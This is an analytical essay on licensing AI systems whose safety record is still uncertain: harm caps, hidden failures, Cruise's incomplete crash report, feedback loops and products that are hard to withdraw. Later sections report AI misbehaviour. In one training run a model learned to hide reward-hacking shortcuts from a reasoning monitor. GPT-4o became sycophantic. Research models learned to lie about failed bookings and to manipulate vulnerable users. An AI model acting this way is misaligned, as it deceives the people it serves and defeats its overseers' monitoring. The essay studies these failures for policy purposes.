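Suppose the regulator will accept at most 20 missed findings beyond the baseline of 10 per 1,000 scans. At the company's figure of 11 misses per 1,000, the cap is 20,000 scans. But the software may perform worse in hospitals than it did in tests. If the regulator thinks the rate could plausibly be 20 per 1,000, the cap falls to 2,000 scans. The regulator could therefore license 2,000 scans at first and permit the other 18,000 only if the early results match the company's figure. For a system whose true failure rate is harder to establish, the regulator can use the mathematics of confidence horizons to set later caps.

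A stopping rule limits the harm if that figure is wrong. The company would have to switch off the software as soon as it missed a 31st finding within the first 2,000 scans. Software that performs as promised would have about a 4% chance of being stopped through bad luck. Software that misses 20 findings per 1,000 scans would have a 94% chance of being stopped, typically after about 1,550 scans. By then it would have missed about 15 more findings than radiologists would have. The rule should also stop the software after a single event that reveals a dangerous design fault, such as an update that makes it skip part of every scan without warning.

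Independent people must be able to measure the milestone before the licence ends. Suppose the company releases its improved version after 10,000 scans, and the regulator requires no more than 80 misses in the next 10,000. If the true miss rate has fallen to 6 per 1,000, the software would pass about 99% of the time. If it has fallen only to 10 per 1,000, the radiologists' level, the software would pass about 2% of the time. A promise to "reduce errors" or "continue improving" could not be tested this way.

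The company would have to leave the improved version unchanged during those 10,000 scans. If it released a new version every month, each would read only about 1,700 scans. A version would miss about 18 findings on average at a rate of 11 per 1,000 scans, and about 10 at a rate of 6. Either rate could easily produce a count of 14, so the regulator could not tell whether the company had kept its promise. A change control plan can allow urgent fixes during this period, but the count should start again after any substantial change.

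The licence should end after a year unless the regulator renews it, so that it lapses if the company misses its target or supplies no evidence. The promise of a better version should not be enough for renewal. Members of the British Commission wanted fast ways to resolve disputes so that long court cases would not interrupt early access. A fast process would help, but the regulator must still decide whether the system stays in use during a dispute. If it stayed in use, a dispute as long as Makena's 30 months would lead to about 50 extra missed findings at 20,000 scans a year, compared with 250 at 100,000. The cap therefore limits the harm from slow enforcement as well as from a bad forecast.

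Automatic expiry can also do harm if a system is better than the available alternative. At the rural hospital with no radiologist at night, switching off the software because a study is late would make patients less safe. If the regulator has given only an evidence credit and early results are good, it could let existing hospitals keep using the software but bar new ones from adopting it. Patients would keep the service, and the company would have a reason to finish the study because it could not expand.

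All these conditions depend on independent data. In the example, radiologists who do not work for the company would have to reread every scan, including those the software marked normal. At least two should read each scan, since one alone would overlook some of the findings the software missed. This would cost more than having radiologists read the scans as usual, so the hospitals would save nothing during the trial year. The company should pay, because it is asking for permission based on a promise, and the hospitals should send the results directly to the regulator. If the company collected the data itself, it could gain a renewal by looking less carefully for missed findings.

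## How deployment can hide early harms

A company can make its system look safer by searching less carefully for failures, but failures also go unrecorded when no one means to hide them. Both kinds of credit depend on failures being found. A regulator who gives an evidence credit expects deployment to reveal that a system is unsafe, and one who gives an improvement credit expects engineers to learn from failures what to fix. If the failures stay hidden, the company neither repairs the system nor loses its licence, and its safety record may improve even if the system is becoming less safe.

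### When the decision determines what anyone finds out

A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. This is an example of *selective labels*, a problem in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives hiring as another example, since an employer sees how well people do the job only if it hires them. The best-known case is bail. If a judge detains a defendant until trial, nobody can find out whether that person would have missed court or committed another crime, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains. Child-protection hotlines have the same problem, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), because officials learn the outcome only for the calls they pursue.

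Medical screening shows how this can disguise a decline. Suppose a health service uses software to screen 10,000 people for lung cancer, and 100 of them have it. The software flags 500 people for further tests, which find 80 cancers. The other 9,500 go home, including 20 who have cancer. The maker then releases an update that flags fewer people, and the service uses it to screen another 10,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer.

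| | First version | Updated version | Does the service know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 500 | 300 | Yes |
| Cancers found | 80 | 70 | Yes |
| False alarms | 420 | 230 | Yes |
| Cancers missed | 20 | 30 | No |

Recorded errors fall by 45%, while missed cancers rise by 50%. A reliability growth model fitted to the recorded errors would forecast further improvement. The drop in cancers found, from 80 to 70, may be a sign of harm, but the service cannot tell whether the update caused it or the second group had fewer cancers.

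*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the naive response of using only the cases with known outcomes. Statisticians often try to correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the cases that most resemble the missing ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that such corrections often fail here, even if the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. If the software never flags a certain kind of faint shadow, there are no tested patients with that shadow to weight more heavily.

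The most direct remedy is a random audit, in which doctors test a random sample of the people the software cleared. In the example, testing 1,000 of them would find about two cancers under the first version and three under the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the service would have to test about 42,000 cleared people under each version, far more than it screened.

The service could learn about the update with far fewer tests by running the old version in the background. If the 300 people flagged by the new version are all among the 500 that the old one would have flagged, the two disagree about 200 people. Testing those 200 would find the 10 cancers that only the new version misses. It would not find the 20 that both versions miss, so the service would also need to follow up the people it sent home, for example by checking a cancer registry two years later. Follow-up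 requires no extra tests, but it comes late and includes some cancers that began after the screening.

Differences between decision-makers can help too. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on similar people often reaching different officials more or less at random, so one official may approve a case that another would have refused. When every hospital runs the same software at the same setting, those differences disappear. A regulator could restore some of them by having randomly chosen hospitals use a more cautious setting, which would require extra tests but would not reduce any patient's usual protection.

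In driving, needless interventions can be hidden errors. If a safety monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, the safe outcome does not show that the braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how engineers can use the logs from before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The reconstruction depends on assumptions about how other road users would have behaved, and the paper's calculations treat its result as correct.

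### Failures that nobody reports

Even a visible failure reaches the regulator only if someone recognises and reports it. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined US adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023 and linked 943 of them to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the 943. These products were not necessarily the most dangerous, since their makers may have reported problems more diligently.

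The reports also lacked much of the information needed to investigate a failure.

| Information missing | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

An engineer who does not know where or when a device failed will struggle to connect the failure to a new scanner, a different group of patients or a recent update. The reports also don't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. A UK government evidence report lists poor visibility of where the health system uses AI among the challenges for regulators.

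Some of the most important errors do not have to be reported. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that tells a patient there is an 80% chance of disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, that does not prove the software malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the software gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is plainly wrong, but no individual case shows this. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless without reporting it.

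*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough check on how much goes unreported. Of 903 AI devices authorised in the United States, 43 had been recalled by August 2024. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no matching report in the US database and no safety notice from any of 18 European countries. This suggests under-reporting but does not prove it, because a maker may find a fault through its own tests, and a search by product name can miss reports. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, so a regulator reviewing a one-year licence would have had to decide before most of these recalls happened.

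Reports of near misses are especially scarce. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports on devices with machine learning, in which 16% described actual harm and only 4% described near misses. Near misses should normally be much more common than injuries, so most of them probably never reach the database. Regulators therefore miss frequent, harmless warnings like the engine shutdowns that were so useful in aviation.

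The reports also provide little evidence of whether a particular change made a product worse. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes reports about TruDi, a surgical navigation system. Two patients who had strokes sued in Texas, alleging that its AI contributed to their injuries. One also alleges that the product was safer before the maker added AI. Reuters could not verify the allegations. The company that now owns TruDi says the reports show only that a system was in use during an operation where something went wrong. A regulator could not determine from such reports whether adding AI had improved the product.

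A change in reporting can also look like a change in safety. Suppose a product causes 100 failures every quarter. Staff report 30% while the product is new, but only 15% a year later, when they have grown used to its mistakes. Reports fall from 30 to 15 a quarter, although the product is no safer. A regulator could detect this by having independent reviewers check a sample of cases each quarter and estimate what share of the failures had been reported.

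Manufacturers submit more than 95% of US device reports, according to RAPS. It also describes a study in the medical journal BMJ that found nearly 30% of reports on all kinds of devices were late or lacked usable dates. Stricter deadlines would help with failures that companies know about. To catch the failures they don't know about, Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA regular updates, perhaps every quarter, on how their systems are performing and where hospitals are using them. A company would then have to send evidence even when nobody had complained, and the regulator would notice if it did not. A duty to report near misses would also help, provided that the regulator does not treat a high count as a sign of danger, which would make the most conscientious companies look the worst.

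The regulator also needs a searchable database. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 databases from around the world. Most did not mark which devices use AI, and information about approvals, accidents and recalls was usually in separate places. One of the researchers, Alastair Denniston, chaired the British Commission that recommended staged authorisation. Unless the databases improve, a regulator would struggle to gather the evidence for moving a product to the next stage.

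### What missed failures do to a clean record

A record without failures is weaker evidence of safety if some failures go unnoticed. If people notice only one failure in ten, 10,000 uses with no recorded failure are about as informative as 1,000 would be if every failure were noticed. The regulator can allow for this by demanding a record ten times as long, but only if it knows what share of failures people notice.

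Doubt about whether the detection works at all is worse, because more operation does not remove it. The self-driving lorries completed 10,000 trips in a mine without a recorded mishap. Suppose the regulator initially thought it equally likely that the software had no dangerous faults or that it would cause a mishap about once in 2,000 trips. If the mine records every mishap, faulty software would have less than a 1% chance of producing this clean record, so the regulator's confidence that the software has no dangerous faults rises from 50% to more than 99%.

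Suppose there is a 10% chance that the recorder does not work. Faulty software would then have about an 11% chance of producing the same clean record, and confidence in the software would rise only to about 90%. Even an endless clean record could not raise it above 91%, because a broken recorder would produce one too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that assessors need other evidence to rule out this kind of explanation for a clean record. The mine could get that evidence by staging 30 mishaps and checking that the recorder catches them all. A recorder that missed one in ten mishaps would pass this test only about 4% of the time.

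Even logged failures can mislead an assessor if the log doesn't record what kind they were. The August 2026 study by Salako and Muhammad quantifies this effect for a braking monitor. The assessor starts out 90% sure that the monitor makes at most about one error in 9 billion decisions, and wants to be 95% sure that its error rate is below some limit. The missing detail makes no difference as long as there are no errors.

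After a single error, knowing its type can greatly change how much more evidence an assessor needs. In one of the paper's cases, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who knows whether the monitor braked needlessly or failed to brake would need about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain the lost confidence. If the log records only that an error occurred, the same cautious method requires roughly a thousandth as many. Under a weaker starting belief about how the monitor can fail, an assessor who knows the type of error could never regain that confidence, however long the monitor ran.

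Recording the type of each error matters because a safe monitor might almost never make one of the two types. An error of that type would be strong evidence that the monitor is unsafe, but an assessor cannot see this if the log omits the type. For old records that cannot be improved, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible mix of errors and using the least favourable result. With two errors of unknown type, the assessor would consider two needless interventions, two failures to intervene, and one of each. The method assumes that the log contains every error, so it does not correct for failures that nobody noticed.

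### How an average can conceal a group

Suppose the scan-reading software improves as its maker promised, from 11 misses per 1,000 scans to 6. In the second 10,000 scans it misses 60 findings, well within the limit of 80 proposed for renewing its licence. But 6 of those misses are in the 500 scans of children, a rate of 12 per 1,000. The other 54 are in scans of adults, a rate of about 5.7 per 1,000. If radiologists miss 10 per 1,000 in both groups, the software has become much safer than radiologists for adults but may still be more dangerous for children.

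The regulator could not be sure of this even if it looked at the children separately. Software that missed only 6 in every 1,000 children's scans would miss an average of three in 500, but by chance it would miss six or more about 8% of the time.

The rule of thumb that it takes about 3N clean uses to rule out a failure rate of one in N also shows how little a small group can prove. Statisticians call it the *rule of three*. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate p that n uses without a failure leave plausible comes from

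(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The table applies the rule to groups of different sizes in a trial of 10,000 scans, assuming the software misses nothing in any of them.

| Group's share of scans | Scans from the group | Highest plausible misses per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 3 |
| 1% | 100 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 260 |

(The rule is less accurate for very small numbers, so the last row comes from the full formula.) Even if the software has a perfect record on a group that supplies 1% of the scans, its true miss rate for that group could still be three times that of radiologists.

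Real software makes some mistakes, which raises the number of scans required. If its true miss rate in a group is 6 per 1,000, the regulator needs about 3,300 scans from that group to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 10 per 1,000. If the group supplies 1% of all scans, an ordinary trial would have to cover about 330,000. Recruiting the group deliberately, for example by including children's hospitals, or combining results from several countries would cost much less. Until those results exist, the regulator can leave the group out of the licence. If it includes the group anyway, it gives the software a larger evidence credit for those patients than for everyone else.

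Babic and colleagues point out that the US reporting system cannot show differences between groups, because each report concerns one event. They suggest that makers regularly assess performance by demographic and social group, and state on the label who they tested the device on. For example, doctors in California could then see if a device had been tested only on middle-aged white men in New York.

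A shift in where people use a system can mislead even more. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 2 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 0.5 in the suburbs, and drives 80% of its miles downtown. Its overall rate is 1.7. The next year, crash rates rise by 10% in both areas, but the company has moved most of its cars to the suburbs, where they now drive 80% of their miles. The overall rate falls by 48%, to 0.88, even though the cars have become more dangerous in both areas. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A regulator can prevent it by deciding in advance how much weight each area gets in the overall rate. Weighted by the first year's mix of miles, the second year's rate would be 1.87, a 10% rise.

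### What Cruise left out

The crash that led to the end of Cruise's robotaxi business showed how a company can withhold the most important facts about a failure. Local News Matters (2024) reports that it happened on October 2, 2023, near Market and Fifth streets in San Francisco, after a hit-and-run driver knocked a woman into the Cruise car's path. The car ran over her and stopped, but its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so the car dragged her more than 20 feet as it pulled over. She was critically injured.

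The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes what Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On a video call the morning after the crash, employees described it without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but technical difficulties kept the agency from seeing that part. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report, which was supposed to describe events before, during and after the crash but also omitted the dragging. Cruise gave the agency the full video the same day, but it did not correct the written report and left the dragging out of a later report ten days after the crash.

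With the dragging left out, the crash looked mainly like the fault of a human driver who had fled. The dragging was the clearest failure of Cruise's own software, and the same hazard could recur in any of its cars. The omission therefore removed the part of the crash most useful for judging whether the fleet was safe.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly for misrepresenting safety information. Liedtke (2024) reported that the Justice Department was investigating by January 2024. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million that September for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). In November Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors agreed to defer the charge for three years while Cruise ran a safety compliance programme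 and reported on it annually. They took into account that Cruise had investigated itself, published the findings and ensured that the employees responsible no longer worked there.

Fines of this size may do little to discourage concealment. Suppose an honest report would cost a company $50 million by delaying its expansion, and a false one has a 50% chance of discovery. A $2 million fine adds only $1 million to the expected cost of lying, so deterrence has to come mostly from the threat of losing the licence. Both kinds of credit can strengthen the temptation to conceal failures, because if a licence widens after a clean record, each reported failure costs the company more. A regulator can reduce this temptation by penalising concealment much more heavily than the failure itself.

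Independent access to data would make the regulator rely less on the company's honesty. A licence could require the car to automatically send the regulator its video and sensor records from a fixed period before and after any collision. In the Cruise case, however, the federal agency received the full video on the same day as the misleading report. Access is useful only if the regulator also has people who promptly compare the records with the company's report.

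### Suppressing the signal instead of the behaviour

An attempt to fix a problem can also remove the evidence of it. Google described such a case in October 2026, from a small training run that was not part of any released model. The problem was reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to write working software might write code that only passes the tests. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can check it for signs of a shortcut.

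Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results of a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Over the course of training, discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

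Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

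This happened in training, and one small run cannot show how often it would happen to a model in use. But a developer could reproduce the conditions by retraining a released model on the failures that its monitors detect. The model might then stop the behaviour, or it might only stop producing the signs that the monitors detect. In both cases the monitors would detect fewer failures, and the developer could present this as an improvement.

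Telling these apart requires a measure of the behaviour that isn't used in training. Google could see that shortcuts were increasing because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. A regulator who gives an improvement credit could require a similar check, in which an independent body audits a random sample of the system's work. The body would withhold its test cases and methods from the developer, but it would have to share enough detail for the developer to repair a serious fault, and then replace any test cases it had revealed.

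## How learning from deployment can entrench early harms

People can start to fix a hidden harm once an audit exposes it, but two other kinds of early harm can persist even when records are plentiful. In the first, the system's own effects shape the data that engineers use to retrain it, so each new version repeats the last one's mistake. Fixing this requires different training data. In the second, everyone can see the harm, but people rely on the product so heavily that nobody wants to withdraw it. Here, users need a practical way to stop using the product.

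### Patrols that create their own evidence

Some police forces use software to decide where to send patrols, based on records of past crime. Officers discover crimes only in the places they visit, so where the software sends them affects which crimes are recorded. This is an example of the selective labels problem. When the software is retrained on those records, its earlier decisions also affect its later ones.

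*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and the urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the police draw a ball at random, put it back and send the officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

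Suppose crime is equally common in both areas, and the officer discovers one on 10% of visits. Because of past habits, the records start with 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. Over the next 1,000 patrols, the officer visits A about 600 times and B about 400 times, and discovers about 60 more crimes in A and 40 more in B, bringing the totals to about 120 and 80. The police now have twice as much data, but it still supports sending 60% of patrols to A, when the right share is half. Chance can move the share up or down, but it has no tendency to return to 50%. Area A has about a 98% chance of permanently ending up with more than half the patrols.

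The loop can also exaggerate even a slight difference between the areas. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the officer discovers crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B eventually gets every patrol. With a gap this small, however, the process is very slow. Starting from 50 records each, B's share would on average pass the correct 52% after about 1,600 patrols, reach 60% after about 67,000 and reach 90% only after trillions. Between similar areas, the practical danger is therefore a bad starting record. Larger gaps are exaggerated faster. In a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, California, one of two areas had only 57% of their combined crime but ended up with all the patrols within 1,000 days.

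Calls from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where officers go. By the researchers' formula, if the software weighted calls and officers' discoveries equally, the busier Oakland area's share would be about 60%, much closer to 57% but still too high.

Their correction is to discard a share of the crimes officers discover in each area, in proportion to how often patrols go there. In the first example, the police would drop 60% of the 60 new records from A and 40% of the 40 from B, keeping 24 from each. A's share of all records would then fall from 60% to 57%, and repeating the correction would gradually bring it to 50%. The police can do this without changing the software, but only if they have recorded how likely each area was to get a patrol. The method also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues warn that it might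 fail if, for example, officers look harder in some areas than in others.

### When retraining repeats a mistake and when it corrects one

Hospitals could create a similar loop. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that predicts survival for patients with severe lung failure. Doctors use it to decide who gets ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, and they exclude anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model gives a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as do others like them. Engineers retrain the model on these deaths, and it now gives similar patients a 0% chance. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save such patients, but the hospital would have no records from which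 to learn this.

Retraining can also spoil a model that works, if acting on its predictions prevents the outcomes it predicted. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 60% risk of a dangerous fall in blood pressure, and doctors treat everyone above 40%. Treatment halves the risk, so only 30 of the patients deteriorate. A model retrained on these results would estimate a 30% risk for similar patients. Doctors would then leave the next 100 untreated, and 60 would deteriorate.

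One remedy is a hold-out set, a group of patients whom doctors treat without seeing the model's predictions. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating needs recent data of this kind. But withholding predictions can harm patients. If doctors in the example withheld the prediction for 5 of every 100 high-risk patients, and would not have treated them otherwise, about 1.5 more patients would deteriorate. Balcarcel and colleagues also suggest models that predict what would happen under each possible treatment. These don't require withholding predictions, but when they rely on ordinary hospital records, they depend on strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

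Retraining doesn't always make such errors worse. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that it can recover the truth even if a model strongly affects its own data. Imagine a website that predicts how many minutes people will watch a video, then gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. Let s be the watch time that comes from the video's quality, β the extra watch time that each predicted minute produces, and δ a penalty that engineers place on large predictions during training. Each retraining replaces the old prediction f with

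(s + βf) / (1 + δ)

Suppose s is 2, β is 0.8 and there is no penalty. If the first version predicts 20 minutes, the next three predict 18, 16.4 and 15.1. The initial error fades as later predictions approach 10, the only prediction that matches the watch time it produces. If β is 1.2, the predictions instead rise from 20 to 26 and 33.2 and keep growing. With β still at 1.2, adding a penalty of 0.5 makes the predictions fall from 20 to 17.3 and 15.2 and eventually settle at 6.7. The scale of these predictions is artificial, but if β is the same for every video, better videos still get higher predictions.

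But the feedback may be stronger for some cases than others. With the same penalty, a video with β at 0.8 would settle at 2.9, while an equally good one with β at 1.2 would settle at 6.7. Hardt's result also requires that the system keep getting data on every kind of case, and that outcomes depend at least partly on something other than the model. If no transplant patients get ECMO, retraining cannot reveal how well they would do on it.

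### What users' approval taught GPT-4o

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o went wrong in a different way, because the data were accurate but measured the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, in the final stage of training, the company scores a model's answers using several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users instead of helping them. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive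 actions.

Ratings can reward sycophancy. Suppose that in 5% of conversations, the user needs to hear an unwelcome truth. An honest model gets a thumbs-up in 70% of ordinary conversations and 30% of these difficult ones, for an average of 68%. A sycophantic model does equally well in ordinary conversations but gets a thumbs-up in 60% of the difficult ones, so it averages 69.5% even though it fails the users who most need honesty.

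OpenAI's tests before release did not include one for sycophancy. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a very large number of people were exposed despite the quick response. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release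 over such behaviour even if the ratings were good.

### What research has found about training on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had described the danger five months earlier in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the models learned to encourage users who wanted support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drug use. In another, a booking failed without the user seeing it, and the models learned to say it had succeeded.

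The harm persisted even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it. The models learned to recognise those users and treated everyone else properly, so their scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change. Attempts to prevent the problem sometimes backfired. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but started talking users out of travelling. The experiment shows that such training can produce these harms, but it used simulated users and 2024 models with at most 27 billion parameters, so it does not establish how often they occur in real products.

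Evidence from real users has since supported part of this. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that Meta trained a chatbot to attract more "Love" reactions. In a live test, the most heavily trained version got 28% more of them, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. A model trained too heavily this way could start ending its answers with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found that conversations with Anthropic's Claude got more thumbs-up ratings than usual when they had a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of the most common type occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

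People may also rate a model lower for being accurate. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned about 400 people to versions of the same model with different instructions. When a simulated user pressed for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for a very sycophantic one. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, but they didn't rate the very sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one.

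Human ratings may contribute less to sycophancy than these results suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between chatbot answers. People chose the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and the preference was often strongest when the user was right. In tests of 14 models, giving the model a user profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A chatbot that remembers its users could therefore become more sycophantic during deployment without any retraining.

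In the GPT-4o episode, deployment probably contributed to a fault and also exposed it. User ratings helped train the model, and OpenAI says they "likely" amplified its sycophancy. OpenAI also relied partly on users' ratings when it judged the model ready for release. Testing had missed the problem, but wider use and complaints revealed it. OpenAI's immediate remedy, within days, was to go back to an older version, which required no learning. The episode therefore supports an evidence credit for a company that can reverse a release quickly, but gives much less support to an improvement credit based on users' ratings.

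Meta's experience with chatbot characters on Instagram and WhatsApp shows the same limit. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind them, each trained partly on conversations with earlier versions. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased use of the characters. The twelfth scored far too high on a reward model trained on user conversations, while its score on one trained on internal conversations fell. In a live test, its users engaged 2.9% less deeply than before. Engineers then limited the first score, and later versions recovered. This is a good example of learning from deployment, but Meta caught the fault because it reduced engagement. The same test would have counted a version that harmed people as a success if it kept them talking.

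### Why products become hard to withdraw

A regulator may have clear evidence of harm and still find it hard to act, because people have organised their lives or work around the product. Users can become strongly attached to a model, as OpenAI found in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5 and removed the option to choose older models, including GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that others cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers within days. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company had underestimated how much people valued GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs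 better in most ways".

OpenAI did not remove GPT-4o for safety reasons, and users' angry complaints about its removal may have been justified. But a regulator that ordered a popular chatbot off the market would face the same anger, and the company, which would be losing subscribers, would have a financial reason to encourage it. Some of the users most attached to the chatbot might also be among the people it was harming.

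Even without any attachment to a product, an institution can become dependent on it by getting rid of the alternative. Suppose a hospital buys scan-reading software and halves its staff of radiologists. The software later deteriorates until it misses 14 serious findings per 1,000 scans, compared with the radiologists' 10. If the hospital switches it off, the remaining radiologists can read only half the scans on time. They miss serious findings in 10 per 1,000 of those, and delays cause harm in 30 per 1,000 of the rest, for an average of 20 per 1,000. Keeping the software is now safer than withdrawing it, although no regulator would have licensed it with a miss rate of 14 per 1,000.

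Dependence also makes it harder to find out whether a product still works. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* notes that a hospital could test a tool by withholding its output for randomly chosen patients. But once the tool is part of standard care, doing so may put those patients at risk. The hospital would therefore do better to start a hold-out group when it introduces the tool, while doctors still know how to work without it.

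An agency can also keep using a tool because it never collects the evidence that might count against the tool. Baltimore's police began using predictive software around 2018, two years after a simulation of Oakland showed that such software could repeatedly send officers to poor and minority neighbourhoods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reports that the force has used these tools without first evaluating how they would behave in Baltimore. The Oakland simulation doesn't prove that Baltimore's tools did harm, but without results of its own, the force never had to decide whether to stop using them.

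### Why nobody can recall released weights

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day because it controlled the computers the model ran on. Some developers instead publish a model's *weights*, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then copy the files, run the model privately and train it further, including to remove its safeguards. If the developer later finds a dangerous fault, it can delete the files from its own site and publish a corrected version, but it cannot delete or update the copies. A regulator can order large hosting companies to stop offering the model, which would affect many ordinary users but not people who run their own copies, and they may include those most likely to misuse the model.

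This can make release harmful overall even when the system improves as promised. In the earlier example of a system that starts out worse than the baseline and then improves, release prevents 50 harms over 30 million uses. If half of the use after the first 10 million stays with the original version, release causes five more harms than the baseline. At least 55% of later use would have to move to the new versions for release to reduce harm overall. The developer also gets no field data from private copies, so it may learn of failures late or not at all.

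Publishing weights has safety benefits too. Independent researchers can examine the model closely, and a hospital that runs its own copy can keep the version it has tested after the supplier releases a new one. These benefits are reasons to allow publishing a model that is already safe enough, but they don't justify an improvement credit, which depends on the developer being able to replace the version people use.

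A model's output can also outlast the model. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* warns that developers train new models partly on public text that older ones wrote, so errors could compound from one generation to the next. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that chatbots and their users could even reinforce each other's false beliefs in this way. Hardt's analysis is more reassuring, because an early model's influence can fade if developers keep adding enough text not written by models.

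### What this does to the case for credit

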